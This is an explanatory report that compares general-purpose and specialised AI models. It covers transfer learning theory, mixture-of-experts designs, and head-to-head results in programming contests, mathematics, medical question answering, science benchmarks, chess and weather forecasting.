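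The same experiments also showed some advantages of specialised training. Hernandez and colleagues had expected other programming languages to help more, and they took the result as a sign of how valuable it is to train entirely on the target task where possible. Earlier training harmed the smallest models, which had about 1 million connections, once Python data was plentiful. These models never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size could make good use of. The researchers call this ossification, as if the earlier training had made the connections too rigid to adapt. They didn't look hard for training settings that would prevent it, and they say large models might behave differently.

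### How later work changed the formula

The 2021 formula leaves out how much earlier training a model has had. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers one that includes it. If p is the number of pre-training tokens plus one, and f is the number of fine-tuning examples, the model's error is

(G + A / p^a) / f^b + E

E is error that no amount of training removes. More pre-training shrinks A / p^a towards zero but leaves G untouched, so there is a limit to how much fine-tuning data it can replace. In this formula, unlimited pre-training multiplies the value of the fine-tuning data by

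((G + A) / G)^(1/b)

If A were three times G and b were 0.5, the limit would be 4², or 16. A developer who reached it could improve further only by collecting more data on the task. How much a general model can save therefore depends on G, which varies between pairs of tasks.

Results in computer vision are more favourable to broad training. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pre-training data affected performance most, followed by model size, while fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes a revised law in which fine-tuning helps slowly at first and then more predictably. If that is right, a developer who tries a small amount of fine-tuning data may underestimate the benefit of adding more.

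It is also unclear when transfer makes a model's errors fall faster as data accumulate, rather than only giving it a head start. A head start becomes less valuable with more data, but a faster rate could let a general model keep its advantage even in fields with plenty of data. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, point out that earlier theory gave no explicit conditions for a faster rate. They study this in ridge regression, a statistical method that is much easier to analyse than a language model.

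### When tasks conflict

Goldfeder and colleagues cite negative transfer as an argument against broad training. It can happen because training on two tasks adjusts the same connections for both. In a network with only two connections, the step that most improves task 1 might be (1, 0), which raises the first connection's weight by one unit and leaves the second unchanged. A developer who trains on both tasks adds this step to the best step for task 2 and applies the sum.

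For small steps, the benefit to a task is roughly proportional to the dot product of the step taken and the task's own best step. The dot product is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Training on task 1 alone would give that task a benefit of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The table shows what happens with four versions of task 2.

| Best step for task 2 | Combined step | Benefit to task 1 | Benefit to task 2 |
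|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |

In the first row, both tasks benefit from raising the first connection, so task 1 improves more than it would alone. In the third row, task 2 benefits from lowering that connection, so task 1 improves only half as fast. Task 1 gets worse only in the last row, where task 2 lowers the connection by more than task 1 raises it. The total benefit in that row is still positive, at 2. In this simplified picture the total can never be negative, because it equals the squared length of the combined step. A general model's average score can therefore keep rising while its performance on one task gets worse.

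Real networks have billions of connections, so different tasks can often use different ones, but this requires more capacity. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on its general scientific model, cites a translation project in which the model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times the size of a model for one pair. Hundreds of separate models would have been larger still in total, so the languages evidently had a lot in common, though not enough for a network built for one pair to handle them all. Google's 2016 network handled 12 pairs at the size of a single-pair model, but with some loss of quality.

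The Shanghai team also had to deal with conflicts between scientific data and ordinary text. Chemical databases are more rigid and repetitive than news and social media, and the team says that simply mixing them can cause negative transfer. The team rewrote database entries as grammatical prose, varied the instructions, and had a strong model write out the reasoning behind bare numerical answers. It also put different fixed instructions before scientific and general examples so that the model could tell them apart. Training on both kinds of data therefore took some work that a purely scientific model might not have needed.

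### Separate experts inside one model

Developers can also reduce conflict by building a mixture of experts, like the translation system that Drexler described. Some layers of such a network contain several small networks, the experts, and a router that decides which of them process each input. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the highest few and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two, the usual conversion gives

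e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27

The layer's output is then 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The other two experts do nothing for this input, and training on it leaves them unchanged.

If the router sends tasks 1 and 2 to different experts, training can update each expert with the best step for its own task, so even (1, 0) and (−2, 1) no longer conflict. The tasks still share the rest of the network, so some conflict can remain. The design also reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Intern-S1-Pro has about a trillion connections but uses about 22 billion of them for each token.

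Adding experts doesn't guarantee that they will specialise usefully. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, took two language models, each with about 8 billion connections, and trained them further on medicine and law, with 393,000 examples for each field. In some versions they copied parts of the original network to make new experts. These are average test scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

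| Version | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.2 | 60.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| Copied experts, unguided router | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| Copied experts, guided router | 68.4 | 69.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much worse at medicine, although half of the new data were medical, and lowered its score on general tests by about 16 points. But its score on one law test, CaseHOLD, rose from 52 to 76, so training had improved performance on some of the material while reducing it on the rest. Copied experts with an unguided router did hardly any better than ordinary fine-tuning.

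In the guided version, Cao and colleagues first trained the router on 256 examples each from medicine, law and general text, so that it learned to avoid irrelevant experts. Then, while training on one field, they changed only that field's expert and the router. Guided routers chose the right expert 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 43% to 70% without guidance. The team thinks fields like these have too little data for a router to learn the difference by itself. Developers usually train such routers on far more text, which may be why the experts in Drexler's example specialised without guidance.

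It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts, because a simpler method, which freezes the original network and adds a small set of new connections for each field, scored 64.5 for medicine and 66.1 for law. Freezing the original network may therefore have prevented most of the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning also did much less damage to the second model, Qwen-3-8B, lowering its medical score by less than 2 points and raising its legal score by almost 3. The amount of negative transfer from combining medicine with law therefore varies between models.

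A mixture of experts can come close to the exception that Goldfeder and colleagues allow, which is a single system containing the equivalent of two specialists. But it is still a general system, because the same network accepts every input and its shared parts can use what it learns on one task for another.

### What unlimited resources would change

Two theoretical results from 2026 cover the case where training works perfectly. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves that a perfectly trained generalist matches every specialist on the specialist's own task.

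Some error is unavoidable when predicting text, because the next word is partly a matter of chance. Dalla Riva's theorem concerns the excess error a model adds by treating two situations alike when the task requires it to tell them apart. Excess error can't be negative, so it can average zero over a set of tasks only if it is zero on each of them. For example, a model that only predicts whether patients have a fever could treat flu and malaria as the same. A model that also chooses drugs has to tell them apart, but this doesn't make it any worse at predicting fevers. The fever model would do badly at choosing drugs because it doesn't distinguish the two diseases.

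The generalist can be perfect only if it has enough capacity to represent every distinction that any of its tasks requires. Dalla Riva also models a preference for simple solutions by penalising distinctions. In the simplest case, suppose that distinguishing two equally common situations adds a penalty of 0.1 bits and reduces the error on one task by 0.5 bits. A specialist in that task should keep the distinction. A general model that divides its training equally among four tasks, only one of which needs the distinction, gains 0.125 bits on average, which still exceeds the penalty. With ten tasks the average gain is only 0.05 bits, so the model does better overall by dropping the distinction. A general model is therefore most likely to neglect details that matter only to a few rare tasks. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training follows this rule exactly.

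Broad training also can't teach a model a distinction that is absent from its data. In one of Dalla Riva's experiments, small models learned to predict code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many nested brackets. Models trained on code with the brackets removed couldn't distinguish correct code from code with scrambled brackets, scoring −0.002. The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. Nobody had labelled any code as correct or incorrect, so the models learned this skill from predicting text, without practising it directly, but only when the text contained brackets.

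The second result, from McDermott, Pollet and colleagues' *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026), is that the best possible foundation model can't beat the best possible single-task model on that task. Any general model that a developer could build within some size limit is also a candidate for the single task, and requiring a model to do other tasks too can only rule candidates out. Similarly, a country's fastest sprinter can't be slower than its fastest decathlete, because decathletes can enter sprints too. McDermott and colleagues call the result trivial and already known, but state it to dispel the idea that foundation models are better even when both kinds of model are the best possible.

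A general model also has to be told which task to do. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to predict whether patients will be readmitted within 7 days, or within 30. A patient who returns on day 20 counts as a yes for the 30-day task and a no for the 7-day task. If the instruction is only "predict readmission", no amount of training can resolve the ambiguity. A model built for the 30-day task doesn't have this problem.

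So on any single task, a generalist can at best tie with an ideal specialist of the same size. Neither result depends, as the No Free Lunch theorem does, on averaging over problems without any pattern. But real specialists are rarely ideal, and any advantage for the generalist must come from limits on data, capacity or effort. Limited data favour the generalist when what it learns from other tasks transfers well, as it did from text to Python. Limited capacity tends to favour the specialist. Limited effort may favour the generalist, because the work of training it serves many uses.

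### A science model and a biology specialist

The Shanghai team compared Intern-S1-Pro, a general model, with an existing specialist biology model on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both had trained on the same underlying biological data. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 to the specialist's 39.2 and scored higher on 17 of the tasks. The largest gap was in predicting protein fluorescence, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. The team concludes that combining general and specialised abilities improves performance in professional fields.

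The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Intern-S1-Pro is much larger than the specialist, and its developers had rewritten the biological data in more fluent language. Either difference could have helped without any transfer from other subjects. The specialist may not be a narrow system, because its creators designed the dataset for language models. The specialist's score of 2.57 on the fluorescence task suggests that it had barely learned the task, so the gap there is weak evidence of how well a good specialist could do. Without that task, Intern-S1-Pro's average lead falls from 13.2 points to 10.1.

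The specialist was also well ahead on some tasks. It scored 63.1 to Intern-S1-Pro's 34.5 at sorting RNA that doesn't code for proteins into families, and 74.3 to 58.5 at predicting interactions between RNA and proteins. Intern-S1-Pro's size and broader training evidently helped more with some tasks than others. Broad training didn't make up for a lack of biological data either. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models without this particular training, scored only 10.2 and 12.0 on the same benchmark. A fairer test of breadth would be to train two models of Intern-S1-Pro's size on the same rewritten biological data, and to train only one of them on the other subjects too.

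### One robot policy or many

In one robotics comparison, specialised systems outperformed a general one. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. On 50 simulated tasks, a single policy for all of them scored 0.452 on the benchmark's Q-score, which appears to give credit for partly finished tasks. Policies specialised for particular tasks scored 0.576, about 27% more.

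Negative transfer is one possible explanation, since a movement that suits one task may be wrong for another that looks similar. Another is that the shared policy lacked capacity, since it had fewer connections than the specialised policies combined. The specialised policies also started from a general model, a network that already connected images with language and that the team had then trained on a broad range of robot actions. The result is therefore better evidence for adapting a general model to each task than for training each system from scratch.

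On the full set of 100 tasks, a collection of policies succeeded in 40.6% of attempts. The team then added a coordinator that processes images and language, tools for diagnosing mistakes, and a component that turns the coordinator's instructions into corrected movements. If a filter slipped while the robot was making coffee, for example, the coordinator could instruct it to lift the filter, realign it and try again. With these additions, the success rate rose to 45.4%. The team added several parts at once, so the coordinator may not account for the whole increase. The best system in this test combined specialised policies with a more general model that supervised them.

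## General and specialised models head to head in programming, medicine and science

In comparisons between general and specialised models in language, code or mathematics, the specialised model is usually an existing model adapted with extra training, a search procedure or a database for looking things up. The result therefore depends on both how good the underlying model is and how much the additions help.

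### A contest system and its successor

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems worth up to 100 points each, with partial credit and at most 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI ran a specialised system, o1-ioi, under these rules in 2024. It was based on o1, OpenAI's first general reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

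In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI describes how it built the specialist. First it gave o1 more reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers, on hard programming problems. Engineers then designed a strategy for the contest:

1. Split each problem into its separately scored parts and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same output on all of them.
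3. Score each group using the public tests, the model's own tests and a learned measure of quality.
4. Submit the best programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest part of the problem.

The engineers tuned the scoring by simulating earlier olympiads. The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points, so the selection strategy added 57. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no strategy, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The system had evidently written many good programs that it failed to pick out.

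OpenAI also tested its models on past contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers on a scale like the one used in chess.

| System | Rating | Share of competitors below it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

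Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. More than half of the gain came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests, which anyone could do with a general model.

The last row is o3, OpenAI's next general reasoning model. It had more reinforcement learning than o1 and no hand-built contest strategy, yet its rating was 510 points above that of o1-ioi. On a chess-style scale, a player with that advantage should win about

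1 / (1 + 10^(−510/400)) ≈ 95%

of the time. On the 2024 olympiad problems, o3 scored 395.64 within the limit of 50 submissions, enough for gold. It had learned some of the specialist's methods without anyone programming them in. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

The comparison is only partly between a specialist and a generalist, because OpenAI still used a selection rule with o3, submitting the 50 programs out of 1,024 on which the model had done the most computation. OpenAI had also trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and a hand-built strategy might have raised o3's score further. But o3 also did better outside contests, beating o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. A strategy that relies on public tests and 50 submissions would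 be little help with such work.

This sequence fits Shah's prediction that more general systems would take over from structured ones, which would then move on to harder tasks.

### The system that beat the best human contestant

A specialised system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 points at the 2026 olympiad, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They ran it during the contest under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students, but it was not an official contestant, and the organisers didn't supervise the run.

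The team fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's general models, Nano, with 30 billion connections, and Ultra, with 550 billion, on solutions to past contest problems. Another general model had written the solutions and the reasoning behind them. The team then used GenCorrect, which works in rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and software discards those that don't work and submits 10 that differ from each other as much as possible. The model then receives the scores and three of the most useful programs for the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

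Before the 2026 contest, the team measured what each step added on the 2025 problems, where the gold threshold was 438.3.

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| General model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | not done |
| After one GenCorrect round | 361 | 344 |
| After five GenCorrect rounds | 468 | 502 |

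Fine-tuning more than doubled Nano's score but added only 31 points to Ultra's. Ultra was already much better at programming, though it also had less fine-tuning. GenCorrect then added 177 points to Nano's score and 198 to Ultra's.

Search didn't make up for Nano's lack of special training, because it can only find good programs if the model writes some. When the team gave the original Nano 200 attempts at each problem and counted its best score on every part, it reached only 272. The fine-tuned version scored 280 with one attempt.

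For the 2026 contest, the team retrained Ultra on solutions by GLM-5.2, a stronger general model. This raised Ultra's score on the 2025 problems to about 356 with one attempt. GLM-5.2 scored about 396, so the specialised model was still worse than the general one with a single attempt. The team then compressed Ultra, which lowered its score to about 317 but made it 3.7 times faster. Speed mattered because the team planned to generate as many programs as possible on up to 760 chips.

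The team also designed a special final round for the contest, in which the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem and tested them before choosing 10. This may not have helped much. In five later runs with the standard procedure, the system scored between 495.0 and 545.8 points, with an average of 521.72, so the contest score was well within the normal variation.

The olympiad result shows how much engineering can add to a general model, but not that a specialised model is better than a general one. To test that, someone would have to give GLM-5.2 the same procedure, chips and time. GenCorrect contains little programming knowledge and depends mainly on a grader that scores attempts quickly and accurately, so it could work for other tasks that have such a grader.

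### Mathematics

Mathematics can provide such a grader, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. This once seemed to favour purpose-built provers. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which specialised in geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. At the 2025 contest, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems working in ordinary language.

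Even this version of Gemini had some specialised help, since DeepMind had given it worked solutions and general advice on olympiad problems. But general training can also improve a model's mathematics. OpenAI reports in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that o1 improved at competition mathematics both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer.

The agents that solved famous open problems in 2026 are harder to classify as general or specialised. A team of agents that finds a proof depends on the underlying model, the software that divides up the work, and whatever checks the results. A general model could do the creative part while a narrow program verifies each step. The team's success therefore doesn't show whether a purpose-built prover with the same computing power would have done worse.

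### Two medical studies with opposite results

In June 2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions, with leading general models. One found that the general models were better, and the other found that OpenEvidence was.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate Expert AI are both built on language models. Neither company discloses which model it uses or how it trained it. Both tools rely heavily on retrieval, in which software searches medical sources and passes relevant text to the model before it answers. The studies therefore compared general models with adapted ones, not with narrow systems.

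The first study began as a preprint. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 500 from HealthBench, a set of health questions with a scoring checklist for each answer. For the version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, the team switched to newer general models and added 100 questions that doctors had asked a GPT chatbot at their hospital, NYU Langone Health. Twelve doctors graded those answers without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a report for the German technology site heise, gives the scores:

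| System | Exam questions (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

All three general models beat both clinical tools on every test, though Claude's lead on the exam questions was tiny. Google's AI search summaries scored 3.27 on the doctors' questions, about the same as the clinical tools. The graders found no significant differences in safety. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

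The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. For each comparison, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw answers from two unnamed systems and, on each of five criteria, chose the better one or called it a tie. In total, 149 doctors made 1,156 comparisons.

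OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. On accuracy, doctors preferred its answer to GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's answer in 14.7%, and the rest were ties. This is a margin of 30.3 percentage points. Averaging a system's margins against its three rivals gives its overall result:

| System | Average margin for accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
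| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

The margin shrinks to 9.6 points if only answers doctors called "much better" count as wins, so many of the preferences were slight. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources.

### Why the studies disagree

In each study, the real questions came from the same type of system that won. Doctors may ask a hospital chatbot and a clinical reference tool for different kinds of help, so each set of questions could favour the type of system it came from. Adam Rodman, a doctor and AI researcher quoted in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes difficult cases to a general model.

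This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored about 25 points below GPT-5.2 on it in the first study but beat the general models in the second, with a 14.1-point lead in accuracy.

However, the two studies scored answers differently. In the first, AI models graded each HealthBench answer on how many checklist items it covered. In the second, specialists chose between two answers using their own judgement. A doctor might prefer a concise answer with good sources even if it does poorly on a checklist. The checklist probably matters more than the use of AI graders, because when Feng and colleagues asked AI models to repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best.

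The studies also tested different versions of the systems. Vishwanath and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's answers for the preprint in September 2025. OpenEvidence and UpToDate have the same exam scores in *Nature Medicine* as in the preprint, so the team may have reused the old answers while updating the general models. The second study used the June 2026 version of OpenEvidence. If OpenEvidence improved a lot in those nine months, both studies could have been right at the time. But a gap in age between the versions can't fully explain the first result, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten both clinical tools in the preprint, when the gap was smaller.

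GPT-5.5 did poorly in the second study partly because its answers were usually shorter, as they were in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its accuracy margin was +2.1 points instead of −23.2. OpenEvidence still had a margin of +17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its win. Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but few special instructions, and better instructions might have improved their answers.

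People have questioned the independence of both studies. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for the second study, supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the doctors finished the survey. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it more strongly than the other graders did (by 33.8 points for accuracy, compared with 22.6). But none of the researchers worked for the company, Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and the team published the questions, answers and ratings.

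OpenEvidence has accused the first team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence says the researchers asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the study after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. The preprint lists Google, which makes Gemini, among the companies he has consulted for.

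The peer reviewers of the first study also objected that general models may have seen the answers to public test questions during training. The team added the 100 doctors' questions in response, and the general models won on those too. The team hasn't published the full set, so others can't check this part of the result.

It is therefore unclear which type of system gives doctors better answers. The second study is larger and matched the graders to the questions, but its questions came from doctors who had already chosen OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that engineering a tool for particular users helps, not that general models can't do the job. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

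### What medical training adds to a general model

Another way to test specialisation is to compare an adapted model with the general model it came from. This avoids most of the problems of comparing products from different companies. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, did so as part of a comparison of 61 models on 30 medical tests. Their main measure is a win rate, which reflects how often a model outscores the others. These are results on the tests with checkable answers:

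| General model | Its win rate | Medical version | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | Baichuan M3 | 0.598 |

Medical training helped the two smaller models, but the largest did very slightly worse. On open-ended questions, however, Baichuan M3 beat Qwen3 by 0.568 to 0.516. The benefit of specialisation may therefore depend on what the general model already does well. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the developers used different training methods.

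The best general models still led overall. Gemini 3 Pro had a win rate of 0.663 on the checkable tests, and GPT-5.2 came first on the open-ended ones. The gap between MedGemma 27B and Gemini 3 Pro was about four times the gain from MedGemma's medical training. A hospital could therefore gain more by choosing a better general model than by adapting a weaker one. If it can only run a small model on its own computers, adapting that model may be better.

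The tests in Medmarks are public, so some models may have seen the answers. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *LiveMedBench* by collecting new cases every week from online medical communities. For each case, software turned the advice of verified doctors into a checklist for grading the models. On cases from January 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 36.8% and Baichuan M3, the best medical model, scored 24.5%. General models' lead evidently didn't come only from remembering old test questions.

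But general models didn't always score higher. On the full set of cases, Baichuan M3 scored 25.6%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.0%. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did the grading, which might have favoured OpenAI's models. The automatic grades correlated only moderately with doctors' grades (0.54).

Medical training also seems to help more with images than with text. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images. MedGemma did only slightly worse on general tests after the medical training, so it hadn't become narrow. General models get much less training on scans than on medical text, which may be why the extra training helped so much.

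### Science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can interpret real laboratory evidence. Experts wrote 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science, based on published papers and their own experiments. A model might have to read a value from a spectrum or decide which conclusion a set of microscope images supports. The questions require scientific knowledge and careful inspection of the images.

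The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while the best science model, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, scored 29.0%.

These averages are weak evidence about specialisation, because the two groups also differ in size and training. The average for general models also depends heavily on which ones the testers include, because their scores vary widely. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), one general model with 4 billion connections scored 0.10 on astronomy questions, another with 31 billion scored 0.39, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.67. All four science models in the laboratory test belong to one series, Intern, so the result may reflect one developer's methods. The testers work at Alibaba, which makes several of the general models.

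The errors suggest why scientific training wasn't enough. The typical model made about a third of its errors by misreading images, for example by taking the wrong value from a curve. It made another fifth by relying on familiar facts when the image showed something else. More training on scientific text would do little to help models read images, and could make them rely even more on familiar facts.

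Intern-S2-Preview-397B does much better on other tests. Its developers report in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) that it beat strong general models on three collections of scientific tasks, including one on biology and one on molecules. Intern-S1-Pro, an earlier model in the series, also did far better than GPT-5.2 on biological sequences after training on such data. Training on an unusual format, such as a string of letters that represents a protein, seems to help a model with tasks in that format. It helps much less with working out what a new experiment shows.

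Specialised training can also make a model worse at general science, at least temporarily. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes how a nuclear fusion team further trained a general model with 49 billion connections on about 1.3 million scientific documents. The more fusion text the model was trained on, the lower it scored on general science questions, mainly because it left more of them unanswered. After the team fine-tuned it on a carefully chosen mixture of examples, it scored nearly 16% higher than the original model. Much of the earlier loss evidently came from changes in how the model answered questions, since a short round of fine-tuning could hardly have retaught it the science.

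## Where purpose-built systems keep an advantage

General models are trained on text more than on any other kind of data, and exam questions, computer code and scientific papers are mostly text. The best-known systems for working with chess positions, weather maps and protein structures, which are not mostly text, are still purpose-built. Medical images are a less clear case.

### Chess and Go

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rated general models on a scale based on the chess website Lichess. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2,071, while the median grandmaster has 2,730. The neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, has 2,987 on the same scale, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Gemini's rating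 is 786 points lower than the Leela network's, so it should win about 1% of the available points in a match between them.

The real gap is larger, because the network chose its moves without looking ahead, while complete engines also search through possible continuations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish had 3,652 points and Leela Chess Zero had 3,444 on a separate rating list for engines in April 2026. Stockfish's developers say in *Stockfish 19* (2026) that their September release gained up to 44 more points.

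General models have improved much faster than that. These ratings come from an independent leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*:

| General model | Released | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 33 to 262 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1,334 | 1,079 to 1,589 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1,963 | 1,813 to 2,112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2,178 | 1,973 to 2,384 |
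| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 |

A program that moves at random is rated 400 on this scale, so o1 played worse than random. The gap to the engines then narrowed quickly until February 2026. The gain since then is well within the margin of error, partly because Gemini 4 Carbon has played only 13 rated games. Ratings also depend on the test. The leaderboard rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,587, almost 500 points lower than Bhaskar and colleagues do.

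Chess engines have an exact simulator because the rules fit in a short program. If each position has 30 legal moves, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, ways to play the next four moves (two by each side). Once an engine finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, so in the best case it checks only about 1,800 lines. The rules also determine who won, so an engine can play millions of practice games and learn from every result.

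A general model playing without tools has to keep track of the board itself. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the position and earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game for illegal or badly written moves. The weakest models needed more than five and often more than ten, mostly in the second half of the game, when they could no longer rely on memorised openings. A common mistake was leaving their own king in check.

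Search explains only part of the advantage, since the Leela network plays without it. DeepMind also trained a transformer on chess alone, and with only 270 million connections it reached a rating of 2,895 on Lichess without search. So a general model's weakness at chess comes less from its basic design than from how little of its training is devoted to the game.

Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so it should favour specialists too, but general models' strength at Go is less well documented.

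### Weather forecasting

Google's WeatherNext 3, a narrow system, sets a new standard for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, according to its developers (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). It produces a new forecast every hour from satellite images and estimates of the state of the atmosphere. Each forecast contains 64 versions of the coming weather, so users can see how uncertain the forecast is.

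General models have no comparable result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reviews forecasting systems built on language models and finds none shown to beat the specialised systems on the main weather measures. These studies don't use a common test, so the gap can't be given as a single number, and it is hard to tell whether it is closing.

Specialised systems lead partly because of the form of the data. WeatherNext 3 predicts surface temperature on a grid with points 0.1 degrees apart, or about 6.5 million points worldwide. With 360 hourly steps and 64 versions, one forecast of this variable contains about 150 billion numbers. A language model that wrote them out one token at a time would finish long after the 15-day forecast period had ended. WeatherNext 3 instead computes whole maps at once, on a mesh that covers the globe.

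Forecasters also have a precise scoring rule and decades of answers. WeatherNext 3 trained on records going back to 1959, using a score that rewards forecasts for being both close and honest about their uncertainty. The score is the average distance between the predictions and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the predictions themselves (including each prediction's distance of zero from itself). Lower is better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees:

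| Two predictions | Average distance from outcome | Average distance between predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 30 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 and 12 | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |

The last two forecasts are equally far from the truth, but the third gets a worse score because it was confidently wrong.

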